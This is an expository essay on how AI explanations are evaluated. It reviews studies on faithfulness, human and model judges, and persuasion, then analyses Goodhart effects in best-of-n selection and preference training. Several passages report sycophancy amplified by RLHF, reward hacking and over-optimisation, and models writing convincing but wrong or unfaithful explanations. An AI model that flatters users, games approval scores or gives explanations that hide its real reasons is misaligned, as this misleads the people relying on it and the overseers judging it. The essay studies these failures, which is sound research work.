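Here C\* is the set of related questions that the explanation bears on, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers, and o(x′) is the answer the system gives. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation bears on six questions and the reader correctly infers the system's answer to five, its precision is 5/6, or 83%.

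On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Chains of thought did no better overall than post-hoc explanations. To check the measure, the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Chen and colleagues then asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning whether their facts were right and their reasoning was coherent. Each question had four explanations, one of each type from each model. Across those four, plausibility and precision had an average correlation of 0.012 (Pearson, which uses the scores themselves) or 0.021 (Spearman, which uses only their order). The correlation between two people's ratings of the same explanations was much higher, at 0.388 and 0.376 respectively. Raters therefore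 partly agreed on what was plausible, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether an explanation predicted the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not make explanations more precise.

The raters were not at fault, because anyone who checks the facts and logic of the Casablanca explanation should give it a high score. A researcher who treats that score as evidence about GPT-4 is making a mistake.

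The study covered only two tasks, each with two possible answers, and two models that are now old. On the second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies, GPT-4 replaced the human readers. Each question had only four explanations, all from related models, so they may have differed too little in quality for raters to detect. Raters might still have distinguished these from the forced explanations, which argued for answers the model had rejected.

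Each precision score rested on only a handful of questions, so noise may have lowered the correlation, but not enough to hide a strong relationship. The agreement between raters shows only that the plausibility scores were not pure noise. A standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.388 for plausibility and a very pessimistic 0.2 for precision, the corrected correlation is 0.012 / √(0.388 × 0.2), or about 0.04. The lack of variety among the explanations could still be hiding a strong relationship.

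Precision is a proxy as well. In the food experiment, people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, but one kind left them worse at catching its errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that every test of faithfulness is indirect and that results can vary with the task and the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests don't suit the explanations that language models give of their own answers, partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. Newer models do better on a related measure. In the best cases, their explanations correct about a third of wrong predictions, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026).

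### Judging which steps mattered

Chains of thought seem to give raters more information, because the steps are written out. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the removed one.

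Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences a later sentence depended on. They also saw how the later sentence would begin if the sentence it depended on were missing. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but these choices were right only 40% of the time. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the system.

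One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that remark led the model to begin differently. Readers could reasonably trace the later sentence to a different one, which repeated the details of the problem. But even without that repetition, the model could find the distance in the original problem, which was still in its input.

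In this test, a sentence counted as influential if removing it changed what the model wrote next, even if the final answer stayed the same, so some of the influences may concern only order or phrasing. Scores were 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. The results show that people can't see these dependencies by reading the text, but they don't show that the arithmetic in it was irrelevant to the answer.

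In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty with an analogy in which you solve a problem on a whiteboard, but your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write whatever helped you to continue. You would leave out many of your calculations, and some of the words might mean something only to you. A visitor who read the board as an account of your reasoning could easily misunderstand it.

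### Overlap with explanations written by people

Paying people to rate every explanation is expensive, so researchers often collect human explanations once and score systems automatically by how closely their explanations match. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined this practice on HotpotQA, a public ranking of question-answering systems. Each system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The score compares these with the sentences human annotators chose.

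In one example, a system had to give the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The annotators marked two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. The system gave the right answer but selected the first of these sentences and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of the sentences it selected were right (P), and it found half of the annotators' sentences (R). The usual score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), which here gives 0.5. But the missing sentence contained the answer, so the explanation would be almost useless to a reader who wanted to check that answer.

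Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones made from correct or random answers and sentences. Participants said, for example, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between these ratings and automatic scores were below 0.5. Earlier studies they review also found weak correlations for written explanations. In one, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.39, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82.

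The link also weakened over time. Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between the main HotpotQA score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to, in some cases, negative. Schuff and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law, since developers were competing on that score. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. There were only ten real systems, so each period contained few of them, and only five people rated each system. If later systems were also closer together in quality, the correlation could have fallen even if developers hadn't neglected what the score left out.

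In this study the human ratings were the standard and the automatic score was the proxy. When the aim is faithfulness, the ratings are a proxy too, and a score for matching a human explanation is one step further from what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human explanations to test faithfulness, because such explanations reflect what people think a model *should* do. Suppose a loan officer writes the reference explanation for the refused application. The officer will cite the income rule, so the income letter will score close to full marks and the letter that truthfully gives the postcode will score close to zero.

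### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of explanations without any reference text. In principle, it can also check an answer itself, and an explanation might help by showing where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by asking models to judge the same answers with and without them.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had LLMs judge a small model's answers to factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted 58% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88% when it also saw the chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, accepted 43% without the chains and 19% with them. The chains helped it catch more errors, but it also rejected more of the right answers. Even the strong judges became more accepting when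 the chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose reasoning looked polished even when its answers were wrong.

The researchers also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the chains, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39% when they came at the end. Irrelevant claims about the brain had the opposite effect on human novices, who found explanations more satisfying with them.

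*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test of models that judge answers about images. The researchers gave 14 judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures likely to cause mistakes. Each question came with one answer, wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation, using a plain justification, a chain of thought, a deliberately persuasive argument or no explanation at all.

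| Average share of answers rejected | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation made the judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Judges also became more likely to accept right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that judges were accepting more answers. The persuasive arguments drew on 41 techniques, including threats, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification.

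Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) from its general readiness to accept (c, where lower values mean readier). If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Applied to the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes only from 0.54 to 0.61. The analysis of individual judges gave a similar result, with a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in the ability to discriminate. The explanations had lowered the judges' standards without making them better informed.

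Judges were slightly less likely to accept an answer when it came with generic text that only looked like an explanation, and much less likely to accept one when it came with a chain of thought taken from another question. They apparently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer, but often failed to check it against the image, even on easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation, and 77% when they saw a persuasive one.

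The effect was largest among the eight open models, which were mostly small. But two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be cautious helped on average, but made one judge slightly worse.

In both studies the judges assessed answers, which they could in principle check. But when the task is to judge whether an explanation is faithful, a language model that sees only the loan file has no more evidence than a human rater that the postcode influenced the decision.

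### What readers can judge

The best defence of human ratings is that explanations are for people. Schuff and colleagues quote the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that "someone explains something to someone" and conclude that an explanation's quality depends partly on who receives it. For example, a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about faithfulness, noting that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but help nobody predict what it will do.

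Readers can also reveal faults that inspecting the system would not. Schuff and colleagues describe earlier work in which people saw text highlighted to show how much each word had mattered to a model. Word length distorted how people interpreted the highlighting, so even accurate highlighting could mislead them. In the HotpotQA study, one participant needed no knowledge of the model to object, rightly, that an explanation "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer" and only described other fights.

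Schuff and colleagues accept that ratings vary between people, but argue that researchers can measure quality objectively within a suitable group, such as developers, specialists or lay users. For letters to loan applicants, the applicants should judge whether the letters are clear and address what they want to know. This argument doesn't cover faithfulness, which Schuff and colleagues take for granted and leave to other tests.

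Even on clarity, complaints are more reliable than praise. Readers who say they can't follow an explanation are almost certainly right, but readers who say they understand it may be overestimating their understanding, as people did with zips. Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which easy scientific arguments convinced lay readers more than difficult ones and led them to underestimate the limits of their knowledge. Relevance is easier for readers to judge, because they know what they wanted to find out. An applicant who wants to know what to change can correctly say that the income letter addresses that question, even though its answer is wrong.

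## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An explanation may help readers judge an answer even if they can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. A false step or a contradiction suggests that the answer is wrong, and a sound argument is a reason to accept it. Researchers have tested this by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and recording which answers they accept.

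### Better judgement and readier acceptance

An explanation can make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can make them readier to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues separated these effects for LLM judges by calculating d′ and c from the answers the judges rejected. Researchers can calculate the same measures from the answers that people accept. If the *hit rate* is the share of right answers they accept and the *false alarm rate* is the share of wrong ones, *sensitivity* is

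d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

with z as before. It is 0 when people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The *acceptance threshold*, c, is lower when people are readier to accept.

Suppose loan officers review 200 recommendations from an AI system, half of them wrong, and accept 60 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones, is 0.51, and their threshold for accepting is 0. After the developer adds explanations, the officers accept 75 right recommendations and 57 wrong ones. Their d′ is now 0.50 and their threshold is −0.43, so they accept more recommendations without judging them any better. If they had accepted 75 right ones and 40 wrong ones, d′ would have risen to 0.93. A study that tested only right recommendations would have recorded the same improvement in both cases, from 60 accepted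 to 75.

### Early studies of convincing errors

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied visual explanations of image classifiers, such as heatmaps of the regions that mattered to a prediction, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the right one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

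The second task is a better test of sensitivity because a tendency to accept everything doesn't help someone who must choose one of four options. The researchers also hid the names of the predicted classes, so people had to rely on the explanations. A score of 40% suggests that the explanations carried some information, but too little to rely on.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, did a similar study with text. They took 500 commonsense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and told language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble" over "control", citing the many conflicts and challenges governments face. People rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the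 explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with explanations by GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5.

The ratings before any explanation varied by up to 0.78 points between the three sets, although the questions and answers were apparently the same. This variation is larger than the largest effect of an explanation, so the figures don't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive. Because the study tested only wrong answers, it also can't show whether the explanations would have raised ratings of right answers by more.

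### Hard exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Such people know enough to follow an explanation but can rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

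The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the last two. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

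| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

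Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People shown a chain of thought accepted wrong answers about as often as people shown no explanation, and accepted right answers nearly 15 percentage points more often. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by nearly 14. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher in all four groups that saw an explanation than with no explanation, and highest with the chain of thought.

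In the paper's results, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation. Yet Palod and colleagues also state that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased false trust relative to the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone and attribute it to people's limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. If so, the explanations gave people some basis for judging the answer.

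Compared with showing the answer alone, two-sided explanations barely changed people's threshold for accepting an answer, while chains of thought and one-sided explanations lowered it. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when accepting an error has serious consequences.

But the sample is too small to establish any of these differences. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the standard error is about 0.18 for each d′ and about 0.26 for the difference between two groups. The largest difference in the table, between the chain of thought and the answer alone, is 0.42, or 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two. Pooling all four groups that saw explanations also gives 1.6. The evidence for persuasion is only slightly stronger. The one-sided group accepted 66% of all answers and the answer-only group 57%, a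 difference of 1.8 standard errors.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty because they treat every judgement as independent. Four of the eight problems each person saw were the same for everyone, so one unusually misleading explanation could have shifted a whole group's result.

Palod and colleagues report that people accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided than with two-sided explanations (p = 0.017), and judged significantly more accurately with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But the intervals for these results are narrower than one would expect from so few judgements. A plain comparison of the counts gives p-values of about 0.12 and 0.15, and the intervals for the paper's own simpler comparisons include zero. A study with about 75 people in each group would usually detect a difference in sensitivity as large as 0.42. If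 the true difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is the 0.10 in the table, detecting it would take more than a thousand people in each group.

Explanations seemed to help most when people didn't already know the answer. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation and 51% to 59% with one. On problems they said they could solve immediately, they judged 80% correctly with no explanation, although there were few such judgements.

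The opposing side of a two-sided explanation may contain little of substance, as the paper's example shows. In it, R1 correctly evaluates an integral, and the arguments against its answer are that someone might forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. Neither mistake occurs in the working, and the same warnings could accompany almost any answer to a calculus problem. Such warnings may make people more careful without helping them locate an error. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, is meant to produce more specific objections.

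### Sources, contradictions and length

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious AI answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. People also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each response offered a good justification.

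| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

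The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. The researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers looked more believable than the right ones.

Explanations lowered the acceptance threshold from −0.61 to −0.86, a shift of about three standard errors. They may also have improved sensitivity, but the gain of 0.17 is about one standard error. Sources alone raised sensitivity by 0.49, about three standard errors, and hardly moved the threshold.

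Sources seem to have helped partly because some people used them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on at least one link, compared with 24% if they clicked on none. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. More than half of the participants never clicked on a link. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, but sources in a chatbot's reply may not be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations by a language model with passages retrieved from documents. Both made checking more efficient, but people who had the explanations were worse at detecting the AI's errors.

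Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones, so some readers evidently noticed the contradictions. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could have affected the result.

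After each answer, people could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. When Theta was wrong, they wrote a question 65% of the time if it gave neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% of the time if it gave an explanation. The figures for right answers were almost the same. Nguyen's hypothesis about clarity predicts this pattern, in which readers end their inquiry sooner whether or not they have reached the truth. The support is only indirect, because Kim and colleagues did not measure the feeling of clarity.

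In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues listened to 16 people as they worked through questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers, and so treated arguments that the answers were correct as if they were also faithful. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it had reached its answers.

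An explanation can persuade through length alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people gave a random right answer a higher estimate than a random wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers did so 75% to 78% of the time. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach people through the explanations.

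In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident in answers with only a statement of the model's confidence. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with only the statement of confidence (57%). Both figures were probably low because the researchers had assigned phrases such as "I am not sure" regardless of the model's confidence. When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate.

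### When readers can check the argument

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 commonsense questions that people can answer without help, each with one right and one wrong answer. They had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued against the right answer, "bedroom", by saying that in many households the bedroom is a communal space.

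| Average rating | Social questions, right | Social questions, wrong | General questions, right | General questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Seeing a supporting argument made people rate wrong answers as more plausible, as expected, but right answers as less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious claim, listeners infer that it must be open to doubt. Language models that rated the same answers gave the right ones higher ratings when shown a supporting argument.

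The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the two groups. The change in ratings with supporting arguments was statistically significant for the general questions but not quite for the social questions (p = 0.069).

These results look worse for explanations than those from the exam problems. With no argument, the average gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was 1.76 points for social questions and 1.94 for general ones. Supporting arguments cut both gaps to just over 1 point, and two-sided arguments cut them to 0.97 and 1.46. The averages don't show how much individual ratings varied, so they can't be converted into d′. People already knew that a bedroom is private, so they could gain little from an argument. Most readers have almost no opinion of their own about an engineering problem, so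 even a flawed explanation may help.

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from a task where people don't know the answer but have everything they need to check the reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each condition. They chose questions so that 60% of ChatGPT-5's answers were right. When people saw only its answers, they agreed with 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw its explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones.

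Being more willing to accept the model's answers can't explain both changes, because it would have led people to correct fewer errors. With the model's explanations, people's overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Explanations by human experts raised it only to 55.5%. Even with the model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles that asked people to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. An LSAT question states everything in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage.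 With a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a verbal description to shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. This could explain the difference, but the two tasks also involved different models and people.

### Whether people prefer the explanations that help them

In the LSAT study, people rated the model's explanations as clearer and easier to understand than the experts', and they also made better decisions with the model's. A developer who chose between the two by these ratings would have picked the more useful explanations.

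The same method would have failed in the study by Kim and colleagues. People rated answers with explanations as better justified than answers with sources, although sources helped them more in detecting errors. Answers with an explanation and no sources received an average rating of 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong, so the average ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

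Palod and colleagues asked people whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. R1 had written the chains of thought while working out the answers. DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided explanations after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no record of how R1 had worked. People still said yes to 83% of the one-sided explanations and only 57% of the chains of thought.

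People's opinions of the explanations had a large effect on which answers they accepted. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful, and 36% otherwise. Half of all the answers were right. The published rates imply that about 55% were right when people found the chain of thought helpful, and 44% otherwise. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 51% and 47%.

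## What happens to explanations when the rating becomes the target

Suppose a developer has a language model write 16 explanations of the same decision and sends out the one with the highest approval score. The score depends partly on accuracy and partly on other qualities readers like, such as fluency, a familiar reason or a confident tone. Whether the chosen explanation is more accurate than a typical one depends on how accuracy and those other qualities vary together across the 16.

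### A model of choosing by approval

Let A be an explanation's accuracy and F its *appeal*, meaning everything except accuracy that raises approval. Each follows a standard normal distribution across the texts the model might write, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is

S = 0.6A + 0.8F,

so raters do reward accuracy, but they give more weight to appeal. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying this by the correlation between A and S gives the winner's expected accuracy:

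1.77 × (0.6 + 0.8ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between accuracy and appeal.

| Correlation of accuracy and appeal (ρ) | Winner's accuracy | Winner's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.45 | +1.60 |
| 0 | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 | +0.49 | +1.22 |
| −0.75 | 0 | +1.17 |
| −0.8 | −0.15 | +1.17 |

If accuracy and appeal are independent, the draft chosen by approval is more than one standard deviation above average in accuracy, even though raters care more about appeal. The gain disappears when the correlation ρ between accuracy and appeal is −0.75, where 0.6 + 0.8ρ equals zero. At −0.8, the chosen draft is less accurate than a random one because appealing drafts are so often inaccurate.

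A correlation that negative is probably unusual, but it could arise when readers dislike the true reason. Readers dislike the faithful drafts for the applicant refused because of a postcode, since those drafts mention the postcode, whereas they like the faithful drafts for someone the system actually refused over income. The same raters and scoring rule can therefore make explanations more faithful for one applicant and less faithful for another.

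Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the general version of this model, in which a proxy is the sum of a goal and an error that may be correlated with it. They prove that selecting for ever higher proxy values keeps raising the goal if the goal varies more than the error. Here the goal (accuracy) contributes a variance of 0.36 to the score and the error (appeal) contributes 0.64, so their guarantee does not apply.

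Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.012 between an explanation's plausibility and how well it helps predict a system's answers. If the same correlation held across 16 drafts, picking the most plausible one would improve prediction by about 0.02 standard deviations. This rough estimate for real explanations is much closer to zero than to the gain of 1.06.

### Why stronger selection can reverse a gain

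In the normal model, drawing more drafts makes a gain or a loss larger but never turns one into the other. With 1,000 drafts the multiplier is 3.24 instead of 1.77. Other distributions behave differently, as a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Share of drafts | True quality | Score |
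|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across ordinary drafts, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, so a developer who checked the score on a sample would be reassured. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 drafts raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. But average quality falls to 0.76 when picking from 16 drafts and to 0.47 when picking from 100, because 87% of batches of 100 contain at least one bad output, and a bad output always gets the highest score.

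A little more selection raises average accuracy if accuracy (A) and score (S) have a positive covariance *among the outputs the system currently gives*, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. In an idealised form of preference training, selection multiplies each output's share by e^(βS) and rescales the shares to sum to 1. Average accuracy then changes with β at a rate of exactly Cov(A, S). In the example, mild selection mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Once the mediocre outputs are gone, only good and bad ones remain, and the covariance is negative because the bad ones score higher.

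For best-of-n, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula. If no two texts tie,

change in average accuracy = n × Cov(A, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of possible texts that score no higher than the one in question. With n = 2, every part of the range counts. With n = 100, a text at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.37 and a text at the 90th has a weight of 0.00003, so the result depends almost entirely on the top few per cent of scores. A correlation measured on typical texts reveals little about that region. The formula also gives zero whenever all the drafts are equally accurate. If none of them mentions the postcode, no method of choosing between them can produce a faithful letter.

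Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The experiment used answers rather than explanations of a system's behaviour, but it confirms that one can predict the direction of the effect from the scores before any optimisation.

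Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as n grows, true quality keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If texts in the top 1% of scores were poor but those in the top 0.01% were excellent, quality could rise, fall and rise again. The result does hold for best-of-n when average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

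The effect of optimising a score also depends on how common extreme errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, values far from the average are much more frequent than in a normal one. If the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error determines which occurs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high reward with no real improvement, even if training penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The reward models measured in that paper appeared to have light-tailed errors,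 but future sources of reward may not.

### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from its goal. These mechanisms often occur together but have different remedies.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for favourable noise. An explanation may score highest partly because its rater was in a generous mood. The top-scoring explanation will still tend to be more accurate than average, but less accurate than its score suggests. Appeal that is independent of accuracy has the same effect in the normal model, where accuracy accounts for only 0.64 of the top score of 1.77. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact proxy can avoid this.

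*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A three-sentence refusal letter is usually more informative than a one-sentence letter, so a reward model may learn that longer letters are better. If training then produces five-page letters, applicants will struggle to find the reason they were refused.

In the *causal* variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but intervening to raise the proxy does not raise the goal. A clear letter from a loan officer may show that the officer understood the file, but training a language model to write clearly does not give it better information about why the system refused the loan.

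*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with a different aim. For example, a regulator might check lenders by asking a panel whether their letters are convincing. A lender that wants to keep using postcodes could try several letter-writing systems and adopt the one the panel likes best. The regulator's test would then reward the lender that best hides its reasons.

### Over-optimisation curves

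Measuring these effects with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of texts, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

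They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of outputs and the original one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

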